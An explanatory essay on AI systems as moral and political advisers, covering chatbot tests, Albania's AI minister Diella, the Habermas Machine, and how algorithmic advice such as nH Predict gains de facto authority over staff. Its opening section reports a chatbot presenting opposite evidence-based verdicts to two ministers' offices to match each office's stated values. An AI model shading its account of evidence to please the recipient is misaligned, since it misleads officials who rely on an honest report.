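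According to AlgorithmWatch's *Summary*, changing a detail such as a minister's name sometimes reversed the policy position that a chatbot presented as based on the best available evidence. The example AlgorithmWatch published is less clear-cut. A policy analyst asks the model to answer two emails before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation, from the offices of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both offices ask what the evidence most strongly supports and want the answer to acknowledge uncertainties. The model's reply to Esken's office presented the evidence as favouring strong regulation, and its reply to Merz's office presented it as favouring caution, both with medium confidence.

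But the emails differed in more than the name. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation and feared that big companies would entrench their power. Merz's office wrote that it worried about compliance costs and barriers to new firms. The analyst had also told the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". Any of these could have caused the reversal. A better test would be to send the same email many times, changing only the signature. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes sometimes had no effect, and that in some cases the chatbot pointed out that the request was steering it towards a conclusion.

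The example is still worrying because real requests look like this. A minister's office usually has a view, and a civil servant who wants a useful briefing will mention it. The better-controlled tests by Blandfort and colleagues also found that a stated preference can shift a model's choice considerably. In the German example, the model gave each office a verdict that matched that office's values and presented it as evidence. It could have given both offices the same account of the evidence and explained that the conclusion depends on whether one fears monopolies more than red tape, which is the kind of conditional verdict Giubilini and Savulescu propose.

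A second example changed only the source of an argument. The model had to rate, from 0 to 1, the strength of the argument that climate science demands the use of every zero-carbon technology, including nuclear power. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model treated the second attribution as implausible. That was reasonable, but the question was about the strength of the argument, which did not change. Many people would instead find a case for nuclear power more impressive when it comes from an opponent, and an official who expected the model to reason that way would misread the score.

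AlgorithmWatch quotes two answers, and neither includes an objection to the word "demands" in the argument. Scientists can estimate how much carbon a nuclear plant would save, but whether a country must build one also depends on how it weighs the cost, the risk of accidents and the waste left to later generations.

### What became of the AI minister

Albania has given a chatbot the title of minister. Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it a new portfolio for public tenders and, according to The Standard's *Diella* (2025), promised that the appointment would end rampant corruption in government contracts.

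Most of Diella's known work is still on the website. A video message for the launch of a procurement reform, quoted in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, gives totals of more than 3 million interactions with citizens and over 160,000 documents with an electronic seal. The plans for tenders are modest compared with the original promise. *Rama on the new procurement model* describes an AI that will analyse risks and prepare paperwork, with a virtual file on each business so firms no longer have to collect documents for every bid. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni. In *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand.

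IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, but as of August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, so the accusations do not show that the system is corrupt. But the case shows why software cannot guarantee clean tenders if it is meant to monitor the people who run it. The government had also not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

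Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees that gave Rama responsibility for the virtual minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, mainly for procedural reasons. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees did not set general rules of the kind the court can review, and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute between state powers.

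The court's full reasons followed a month later and are summarised in Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court held that Diella is a platform for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet. The official to whom the law gives the task remains responsible for anything done through it. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), two dissenting judges would have struck the decrees down as unconstitutional.

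The world's first AI minister is legally an office tool, and it is not much of a moral adviser. Helping somebody find a form involves no moral judgment, and checking a bid against fixed criteria involves little. Whoever sets the criteria faces the moral questions, such as how much a lower price should count against better working conditions. Risk analysis also requires somebody to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, because a system that flags more bids will catch more corrupt firms but also put more honest ones under suspicion. If officials use the software's default setting without considering this trade-off, they are unknowingly taking moral advice from the software.

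### The argument from competent government

Kristersson and Wildberger chose to consult chatbots, but according to one philosophical argument, governments may one day have a duty to do so. The argument starts from the American philosopher Jason Brennan's competence principle, under which a government presumably wrongs people if it takes away their life, liberty or property, or seriously harms their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. Under this principle, governments owe people the best decisions they can reach with reasonable effort, though not perfect ones.

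The next step in the argument is that this duty covers methods as well as effort. A health ministry that guessed at infection rates when it could have used a cheap and reliable test would fail in its duty, however hard its staff worked. So if a provably better way of making political decisions becomes available, governments must adopt it unless they have an overriding reason not to.

The argument's next premise is that human political judgment could be much better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for many years and found that those with more expertise were more confident but no more accurate. Simple statistical rules did at least as well. In an analysis of 136 studies that compared expert judgments with mechanical predictions, mostly in medicine and psychology, the mechanical predictions were clearly more accurate in about half and roughly as accurate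 in most of the rest. If engineers could build an AI system that was more accurate than politicians and ethically robust, governments would have to consult it on all public business.

The duty is to *refer* to the system, which is much weaker than a duty to *defer* to it. Ministers would ask for its suggestions, take them seriously and use them to re-examine their own opinions, but they would still make the decisions. Until an ethically robust system exists, governments may experiment with AI advice but are not obliged to seek it.

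Most of the evidence for this argument concerns predictions, which can eventually be checked. It supports using good statistical tools to estimate how many deaths each vaccination order would avert, but it doesn't show that a machine would be better at choosing between saving more lives and saving more years of life. Some of the evidence of human weakness also looks less convincing now. A famous study found that Israeli judges granted parole less often as they approached a meal break, but critics later pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who rarely succeed, tended to come last in each session. LLMs also have distortions of their own, such as the exaggerated preference for inaction that Vanessa Cheung's team found.

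The hardest condition to meet is that the method be *provably* better. One proposal is for researchers to simulate history, running a decision many times with different policies and circumstances to see whether the system's choice leads to the best outcome. This could help where nearly everyone agrees which outcome is better, as with peace or lower unemployment. But when a government moves closer to a formerly hostile country, some people will see progress towards peace and others a betrayal of old allies, and a simulation can't show which view is right.

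Defenders can reply that the system only has to do better than politicians, and that if nobody can tell whether it chose the best option, nobody can tell whether it did any harm. This reply seems to defeat their own argument, because the same uncertainty means nobody has proved that the method is better, and without that proof there is no duty to adopt it.

The argument can be saved by limiting it to decisions on which people share the goal. If everyone wants fewer road deaths and a system reliably finds cheaper ways of preventing them, it is hard to defend a transport minister who refuses to look at its suggestions. But in such cases the system gives advice about means. On the questions that divide a parliament, reasonable people start from different values, and a proof that convinced those who want to save the most lives would not convince those who think the state owes most to the poor.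 The minister therefore has no duty to treat an AI's verdict on such questions as better than her own, though consulting it might still help her notice a group she has overlooked.

The difference between referring and deferring may also be hard to maintain. Since people often misjudge how much a chatbot has influenced them, a minister could defer while believing she had only referred. And if the law declared a system superior, a minister who overruled it and was wrong would be in a much worse position than one who made the same mistake by following it.

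### Whether better decisions would be enough

Even if a machine were proved to make better political decisions, it might not have the right to make them. *The Perfect Politician*, by Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Spain, examines this problem by imagining an "algocrat". This AI ruler has read everything in digital form, corrects for the biases in what it has read, and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It knows what citizens want but decides for itself when that matters. Lechterman compares it with three justifications of democracy.

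The first justification is *instrumental*, and holds that democracies are legitimate because they tend to protect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully and make people better off. Instrumentalists can object that today's AI is biased and vulnerable to hackers. But if engineers solved these problems and the algocrat produced better results, a consistent instrumentalist would have to hand over power to it.

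On the *egalitarian* justification, democracy is valuable because giving some people more power than others implies that they are worth more. Lechterman doubts that this excludes the algocrat, because it would not live among citizens as a superior class or claim privileges. That is true of the machine, but it is less clear that it is true of the people behind it. He makes a similar point in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) about the physicist César Hidalgo's idea of giving every citizen a software agent that would negotiate laws with everyone else's. He says the experts who designed the algorithms would then be the real kingmakers. The same would apply to an algocrat, since somebody would have to build it, maintain it and decide when to replace it.

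The third justification is *autonomy*. People who take part in making laws can see their society as partly their own work. Under an algocrat, they might live better but still feel like guests. Lechterman thinks autonomy may explain what is distinctive about democracy, but he is unsure how much weight it has, because many people might give it up if doing so greatly reduced injustice.

If the vaccine minister only consults an AI, she still makes the decision and voters can still remove her. So none of these objections rules out AI advice, but each applies to some extent if the advice decides the matter in practice. The autonomy objection seems the most relevant. Citizens are meant to be able to recognise a law as the result of arguments they could have joined. If the decisive argument came from a chatbot in a private conversation, and the ministry denies that the conversation was official,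 nobody outside the ministry could have answered that argument.

Some designs try to strengthen the link with citizens by taking the adviser's values from them. In Jamie Susskind's *data democracy*, which Lechterman also discusses, a central system would build a detailed picture of public opinion from data such as people's purchases, journeys and searches, and politicians would use it when they make laws. The vaccine minister could then enter values inferred from this data. But behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people value. Someone who scrolls through bad news until two in the morning may wish that she didn't, and shopping records don't show whether people think a bus driver should be vaccinated before a pensioner. Some preferences also rest on ignorance or hatred, and Lechterman asks whether these should count equally. He adds that people often find out what they think by arguing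 with others, which data democracy leaves no room for.

### A machine that looks for common ground

AI could also help citizens conduct that argument without recommending anything of its own. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in Science in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that laws are legitimate if the people they affect could agree to them in free and reasoned debate.

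A small group, typically about five people, receives a political question, and each member privately writes an opinion. An LLM drafts several possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings. The group sees the winning draft, each member writes a criticism of it, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

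The election pushes the result towards common ground because the voting method favours a draft that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. Suppose five people discuss the vaccine order and the LLM writes three drafts. Draft A puts the over-75s first, draft B puts the workers first, and draft C reserves most doses for the over-75s and some for the workers at highest risk.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
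|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | C | B |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

If only first choices counted, A and B would tie with two votes each and C would come last with one. But in two-way votes, C beats each of the others by three to two, so C wins.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by an average of about eight percentage points after the discussion. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. The researchers analysed the texts and found that the successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's.

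These are good results, but a preference of 56% is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system did not check facts, so five people with the same false belief about vaccines could have received a well-written statement of it. The system also aims for agreement, which does not guarantee a right answer. Draft C may be the fairest order or only the one that the fewest people in the group dislike, and the over-75s who would die because some doses went to the workers are unlikely to be in that group. However, this kind of system avoids one objection to moral advisers, because the values come from the participants, who can see the statement and reject it. The designers still influence the outcome through the voting method they choose and the drafts that the LLM happens to write.

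Experiments include only people who have agreed to take part, and others may be less willing. In a 2025 survey experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch described a public deliberation to 1,850 Germans and varied whether AI or people would carry out tasks such as moderating the discussion. Respondents were less willing to join when AI did the work, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. Those who saw more benefits in AI for society were less put off. If this also holds for real assemblies, an AI mediator could bring participants closer together but make them less representative of the public. Lechterman nevertheless counts the Habermas Machine among the tools he would like to see more of, because it strengthens human judgment without replacing it.

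### What the public accepts

Many voters might welcome much more than mediation from AI. In a frequently quoted 2021 survey by IE University, which Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support exceeded 75% in China but was 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain.

The survey dates from before ChatGPT, when few respondents had used anything like a modern chatbot, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its question was also about giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, which is different from having politicians consult one. Some of the enthusiasm probably came more from frustration with politicians than from confidence in machines.

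People give more varied answers when a survey names the task. In IE University's 2024 survey of Europeans, about four in five accepted governments using AI to manage traffic, but nearly two thirds opposed using it for parole decisions. Neither question describes an adviser, so it would be risky to infer from the answers what respondents think of ministers who ask chatbots for a second opinion. But the two tasks differ in roughly the same way as the two parts of the vaccine minister's question, because managing traffic calls for calculation and deciding on parole calls for judgement.

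## How advice turns into authority inside institutions

In every use described so far, a human keeps the right to reject the machine's advice. That right may be of little use to a doctor or an official if rejecting the advice brings extra work, a reprimand or a lawsuit, while following it does not. Advice has *de facto authority* when people treat it as settling the matter even though no rule requires them to.

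*Legal authority*, by contrast, comes from a rule. Research ethics committees have it, while most hospital ethics committees do not. De facto authority also differs from deserved trust, which an adviser earns by giving good advice. Staff may follow a poor system because they are afraid to contradict it, even while they ignore an excellent ethicist whom nobody likes.

De facto authority does not require deference either. Someone who defers to an adviser thinks that the adviser knows better. But an employee can follow advice she is sure is wrong because her manager will ask questions if she doesn't. The volunteers in the experiments on reliance had no managers, so those experiments could not detect this.

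Staff may rarely override a system's advice because the system has de facto authority over them or because the advice is good, so a low override rate alone doesn't establish authority. Suppose staff reject 1% of a system's recommendations. They may have privately disagreed with only that 1%, in which case they were free to act on their judgment. But if they disagreed with 20%, they kept quiet in 19 of every 20 cases where they had an objection. Institutions rarely record private disagreement, so most of the evidence below is indirect.

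### When it pays to override

This simple model is only an illustration of how a careful person can end up following advice that she thinks is wrong. A member of an ethics committee must accept or override a system's recommendation, and exactly one of the two choices is right. After considering the advice, she thinks her own view has probability *p* of being right. If she departs from the advice and is wrong, she personally suffers a loss *C<sub>d</sub>*, for instance in blame. If she follows it and it is wrong, her loss is *C<sub>f</sub>*. She loses nothing if her choice is right.

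Overriding then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C<sub>d</sub>*, and following has an expected cost of *pC<sub>f</sub>*. If she only wants to protect herself, she overrides when

$$p > \frac{C_d}{C_d + C_f}$$

When *C<sub>d</sub>* and *C<sub>f</sub>* are equal, the threshold is 50%, so she does what she thinks is right. When *C<sub>d</sub>* is four times *C<sub>f</sub>*, the threshold is 80%. Suppose she is then 70% confident that the ventilated patient should have a time-limited trial, but the system recommends withdrawal. Because 70% is below the threshold, she goes along with withdrawal, even though she thinks it more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. The formula doesn't include the patient's interests. Real committee members have consciences and will override the system more often than this, but they may still defer to protect their careers.

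Even a correct override usually takes some effort. If every override adds a fixed burden *k* in time and paperwork, the threshold rises to (*C<sub>d</sub>* + *k*)/(*C<sub>d</sub>* + *C<sub>f</sub>*). With *C<sub>d</sub>* and *C<sub>f</sub>* both at 1 and *k* at 0.3, the threshold is 65%. Once *k* is as large as *C<sub>f</sub>*, she never overrides, however certain she is.

Hard moral cases have no answer key, so a "wrong" decision here can only mean one that other people later judge to be wrong. If nobody reviews decisions that followed the advice, *C<sub>f</sub>* shrinks. When it falls to a tenth of *C<sub>d</sub>*, the threshold is 91%.

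### Too little time to disagree

A doctor can accept a recommendation with little more than a signature, but to reject it she has to read the case closely enough to form her own view and then write down a reason. This extra work, *k*, burdens understaffed institutions most, including the small hospitals that have no ethics consultation service. Automation bias may also lead hurried staff to accept the output without forming a view at all.

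Poland tried something similar in its job centres between 2014 and 2019. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person, and a computer used 24 items of information, such as age, education and readiness to work, to assign them one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the scheme treated as furthest from finding work, could use very few of the programmes.

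The computer's result was formally a suggestion that the clerk could change. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, studied the scheme in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred (the figure usually given is 0.58%). Accounts of the scheme attribute this to clerks' lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors, and belief that the computer was objective.

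The figure does not prove that clerks suppressed their own judgment. Some may have agreed with nearly every result, and others could have got the profile they wanted by recording an interview answer differently, which would not count as a change. Still, it seems unlikely that a short questionnaire sorted more than 99% of people as an attentive clerk would have. The sorting also rested partly on a moral decision that scarce help should mostly go to people with better prospects instead of those in the greatest difficulty, and the clerks saw that decision only as a score on a screen. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified the data it used. The government abolished the scheme the following year.

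### Cheaper than an ethicist

Most American ethics services handle so few cases that a salaried ethicist is very expensive per case, whereas a chatbot costs almost nothing. This difference can increase a system's authority without anyone intending it. A hospital might buy a system to support its ethicist, and a year later the finance director might ask why it is paying for both. If the ethicist is then dismissed, a doctor who doubts the system's advice has no colleague who can tell her that her doubts are justified, and fewer people are likely to notice when following the advice was a mistake.

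This sequence is conjecture, and no hospital has been documented going through it. But a company's income can also depend on the decisions themselves, as it did in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage is the privately run, taxpayer-funded alternative to Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. A company called naviHealth offered to manage Medicare Advantage members' care after they left hospital and to share any savings with their insurers. Its main product was nH Predict, an algorithm that compares a patient with six million others in a database and estimates, among other things, when she will be ready to leave a nursing home. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, traced its history in a series collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 in a deal valued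 at $2.5 billion.

A company paid out of savings earns more when stays are shorter, so it would want its staff to follow the predictions. A day in intensive care is also expensive, so a hospital that pays for a moral adviser would have a financial interest in how readily the adviser recommends ending treatment.

### Records, targets and nH Predict

Software records what it recommended and what staff then did. A manager can list every case in which staff departed from the advice in seconds, but has no similar list of cases in which they followed it but shouldn't have. Managers therefore ask about the departures, and the rate of departure can easily become a measure of performance.

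NaviHealth seems to have gone further. According to *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' description of the STAT series, the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who did not comply risked dismissal. If an employee had 40 patients with projected stays of 15 days each, or 600 days in total, the target would allow six extra days across all of them.

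Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm used by her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, predicted a nursing home stay of 15 days. The insurer stopped paying shortly after the predicted date, when staff still had to move her with a hoist. She went home after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000, which a judge later ruled the insurer should pay in full. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents such patients, told STAT that the algorithm "ends up being a hard-and-fast rule", although firms call it suggestive.

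UnitedHealth denies this. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group's lawyers describe nH Predict as a care-planning tool. They say that only doctors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria and don't rely on the tool. About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists judging by the company's examples, review ongoing stays. The coordinators may approve further days but not refuse them, and they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors.

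Even on this account, the prediction has some influence, because the coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be there. A coordinator whose job depends on the predicted date has a motive to refer a patient once that date arrives, so a doctor might receive the case because of a prediction she never sees.

There is also evidence that at least one doctor used the number. In June 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the insurer issued the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified. KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* describes the algorithm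 as only a first guess until UnitedHealth took over naviHealth and told staff that the decisions were no longer really theirs. Walter's case complicates that account because she lost her coverage almost a year before the takeover, though it is only one case, at a different insurer.

Families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and the courts have not yet decided whether the algorithm in effect made the decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because the insurer had promised in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict "to supplant physician decision-making", and on how it evaluated,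 paid and disciplined the coordinators. The company may withhold the source code. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the families to seek class-action status and an expected trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence and told both sides to propose new deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

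HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a newsletter article critical of the insurers, traces the widely repeated claim of a 90% error rate for nH Predict to the families' complaint. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, fewer than two in a thousand denials were reversed on appeal. Patients with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal, so the 90% rate may not hold for all denials.

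The US health department's inspector general has published firmer numbers, but about a different decision, whether to approve admission to a nursing home. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) covers requests from June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed, or 97% of those naviHealth had issued. But UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. The figures are therefore a reason to worry about naviHealth's reviews, but they don't show what the algorithm contributed.

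According to the Minnesota court's summary, the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The same caution applies here, because the insurer began using naviHealth's staff and software together, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone.

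An estimate of how long a patient will stay is a prediction, but people gave it a moral role when they treated the time similar patients had needed as the time this patient was owed. A moral adviser would remove that step, because its output would already be advice on what staff ought to do.

### Fear of liability

Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*, describes an invented case in which legal risk might influence a doctor's decision. An AI tool classifies a patient as a high suicide risk and recommends holding him in a psychiatric unit. His doctor disagrees. Under hospital policy the decision is hers, but she worries about being sued if she rejects the recommendation. Benjamin Collins of Vanderbilt University Medical Center and his colleagues wrote the case after searching for real ethics consultations that involved AI and finding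 none. Collins suspects that such problems may occur without anyone bringing them to an ethicist.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that her worry has some basis. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the doctor gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose. Participants apparently gave doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI's advice.

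The study predates today's chatbots, but a newer one has similar findings. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* in NEJM AI in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan, and varied what an AI system had found on the same scan. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient who was suing.

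| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI had flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Overriding a correct alarm clearly hurt the radiologist's case, while it helped her little, if at all, when the AI agreed with her. As a rough exercise, we can use the last two rows as *C<sub>d</sub>* and *C<sub>f</sub>* in the override model. The threshold would then be 73/(73 + 50), or about 59%, for the brain bleed and about 55% for the cancer. If these jurors are typical, the law alone would make people somewhat too reluctant to override, and a threshold near 80% would require other pressures. A frightened doctor, however, may act on a much higher figure than the true one.

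The results may not carry over from diagnosis to ethics. The jurors knew that the radiologist had missed a real bleed. If a doctor continues ventilation against a system's advice, no later scan will show whether she should have. A court is also likely to ask other questions first, such as whether the patient or a lawful surrogate consented. A doctor who respects a competent patient's refusal has a strong defence whatever a chatbot recommended.

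Jurors might even punish a doctor for *following* a machine on a moral question. Myers and Everett's participants expected to blame people more for acting on an AI's moral advice than on a human's. If jurors reacted the same way, *C<sub>f</sub>* would rise and doctors would be under pressure not to follow the machine.

An ethics adviser could still be harder to override than a diagnostic one in one respect. When Bernstein and colleagues also told participants how often the AI raised false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 73% to about half. A radiologist's lawyer can look up that rate, but nobody can state one for advice on hard moral cases, so a doctor's lawyer would have to argue about the particular case.

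### Treating like cases alike

If one hospital stops ventilation after two weeks and another nearby continues for two months, the families can fairly ask why. Managers have good reasons to want similar cases treated alike, and a system that every ward consults seems to offer a common starting point. A doctor who departs from its advice then appears to be granting or withholding a favour. She has to show that her case is unusual, but doctors who follow the advice don't have to show that it suits their patients.

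Treating like cases alike is difficult because someone has to decide what makes two cases alike. Christina Zitting, who managed patients' care arrangements at a Texas hospital, complained that naviHealth would not approve a skilled nursing stay for anyone able to walk 50 feet, even someone who lived alone or had poor balance. Under that rule, two patients who can each walk 60 feet would both be refused, even if one goes home to a healthy husband and the other, who would be much worse off, to an empty flat with stairs. This is only her side, but any system that works from a fixed set of inputs can have this problem. Staff then have to argue for an exception each time a patient's needs depend on something the inputs leave out.

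An LLM can consider the stairs and the empty flat if somebody mentions them. But it may not give managers the uniformity they hope for, since Blandfort and colleagues found in tests that adding a single sentence could change a model's choices considerably. Two wards that describe the same patient slightly differently could get different verdicts, and each verdict would have the authority of the hospital's common standard.

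### Advice as political cover

An adviser can be useful to a minister even if it never changes her mind. If her vaccination order turns out badly, she can tell parliament that she followed the best ethical advice available. The more blame shifts to the adviser, the lower her *C<sub>f</sub>*. Publishing the advice also raises her *C<sub>d</sub>*, because the opposition can quote it against her if she departs from it.

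England's 2020 exam grades show how such a defence can work out. The government had cancelled exams because of Covid-19, and the exam regulator used an algorithm to calculate A-level grades, which decide most university places. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. The education secretary had told the regulator to keep results broadly in line with earlier years, which was a decision about fairness between pupils in different years. After protests, the government went back to the teachers' grades, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson told a school audience that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their results. The head of the regulator resigned and the education ministry's top civil servant lost his job, while the education secretary stayed in office for another year. Many of the protesters, however, had blamed ministers from the start.

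Like a doctor who rewords her question, a minister can also keep asking until she gets advice that suits her, and publish only that advice. The published advice then constrains her officials and embarrasses her critics, but it doesn't constrain her, because she chose it.

### Whether anyone is left to answer

Suppose a hospital turns off a patient's ventilator, and the patient's son asks who decided. The doctor refers him to the committee's recommendation. The committee says it followed the AI system's advice, the vendor says its product only advises, and hospital policy leaves the decision to the doctor. Each answer may be accurate, but together they leave the son with no one to challenge about the decision.

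Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost like this an *ethics sink*. They define it more exactly as a gap in responsibility that people fail to notice because they wrongly treat the machine as a moral agent. They consider this a mistake because punishing a program gives nobody a reason to do better. Holding people responsible works because they care about losing their freedom, income or rank, and will change their behaviour to avoid it. An engineer can make a program respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove the response or delete the program's memory of what it did. This argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

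Schmitz and Bryson argue that using AI does not have to create ethics sinks. Where one exists, somebody designed the software or the organisation in a way that allowed it. This seems right about naviHealth, because an algorithm cannot set a 1% target, and whoever set it can be asked to defend it.

A named person usually remains formally responsible for a decision, so a sceptic may object that there is no sink. The doctor signs the order, just as Sparrow's Adam stays responsible for what happens to his father. But a signature doesn't show that anybody exercised judgment. The insurer Cigna faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients asked a California court in October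 2026 to let them sue on behalf of three million people. If the allegation is true, doctors considered hardly any of the denials for which they were formally responsible.

Naming a responsible person can go wrong in two opposite ways. The person may take the blame for something she had no real power to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car built to absorb a crash. Or the person may escape blame too easily. Schmitz and Bryson describe the traditional bargain of public service, in which officials give up much of their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. If following an AI system's advice becomes part of the expected procedure, officials who follow it get the same protection, even though no legislature approved that advice as a rule.

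Schmitz and Bryson are fairly confident that people can remain meaningfully responsible, because they can check a system's output without understanding how it works. In their example, an AI tool highlights the points on which two documents disagree, and an official reads the documents to see whether it found the right ones. An ethicist could check a summary of a patient's record in the same way. A moral verdict is harder to check, because she can compare it only with the conclusion she would reach by working through the case herself. Staff who bought the system because they had no time to work through cases will have trouble checking its verdicts.

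### One error in many hospitals

A human ethicist who gives too little weight to treatment refusals by patients with a history of depression will give bad advice in perhaps a handful of cases a year. If half of the roughly 68,000 annual ethics consultations in the United States relied on one system with the same fault, and 2% of those cases involved such refusals, the fault would affect 680 patients a year. Human ethicists might make just as many mistakes in total, but their mistakes would differ, so a patient's family could seek a second opinion or move her to another hospital with some hope of a different answer.

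Suppose each adviser has a 20% chance of missing a particular problem. If three advisers judge the case independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the three are copies of one system working from the same information, that chance stays close to 20%. Buying systems from different companies may not make them much more independent, since the models that Mugu and colleagues tested agreed with one another far more than with doctors.

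Agreement between hospitals would also hide the fault. Staff often discover that a local habit is questionable when a new colleague does things differently. If every hospital gives the same advice, that advice looks like the settled view of the profession and becomes even harder to depart from.

Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's argument that government officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another, so some will question an instruction that others would carry out. Something similar happened at NaviHealth, where some employees objected that the technology was taking over their clinical judgment and took their concerns to reporters. If an organisation replaced such employees with software, fewer people would be there to object.

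This kind of concentration already exists in American health insurance. HHS OIG found that in June 2024 naviHealth alone processed half of the requests for nursing home admission that 19 insurance organisations received. The concentration did help inspectors, who could see a pattern in one contractor's decisions that nobody would have found in those of a thousand separate reviewers. A developer can also correct a faulty system for every hospital at once, whereas retraining thousands of committee members would take years. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and the update that removes it could introduce another in every hospital on the same day.

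## Safeguards and what each can prevent

*Meaningful oversight* of an AI adviser exists when the person who decides has the time to consider the case, the information to judge the advice, the competence to use that information, and the freedom to reject the advice without penalty. All four are necessary. An expert ethicist with the full record can oversee little if she has only ten minutes to read it, or if she has a week but her contract depends on how often she agrees with the AI.

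*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses a similar list that also includes motivation, since someone who has the opportunity to check may not bother. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an institution has to assign people to oversight and train them, and should judge the arrangement by whether it reduces harm.

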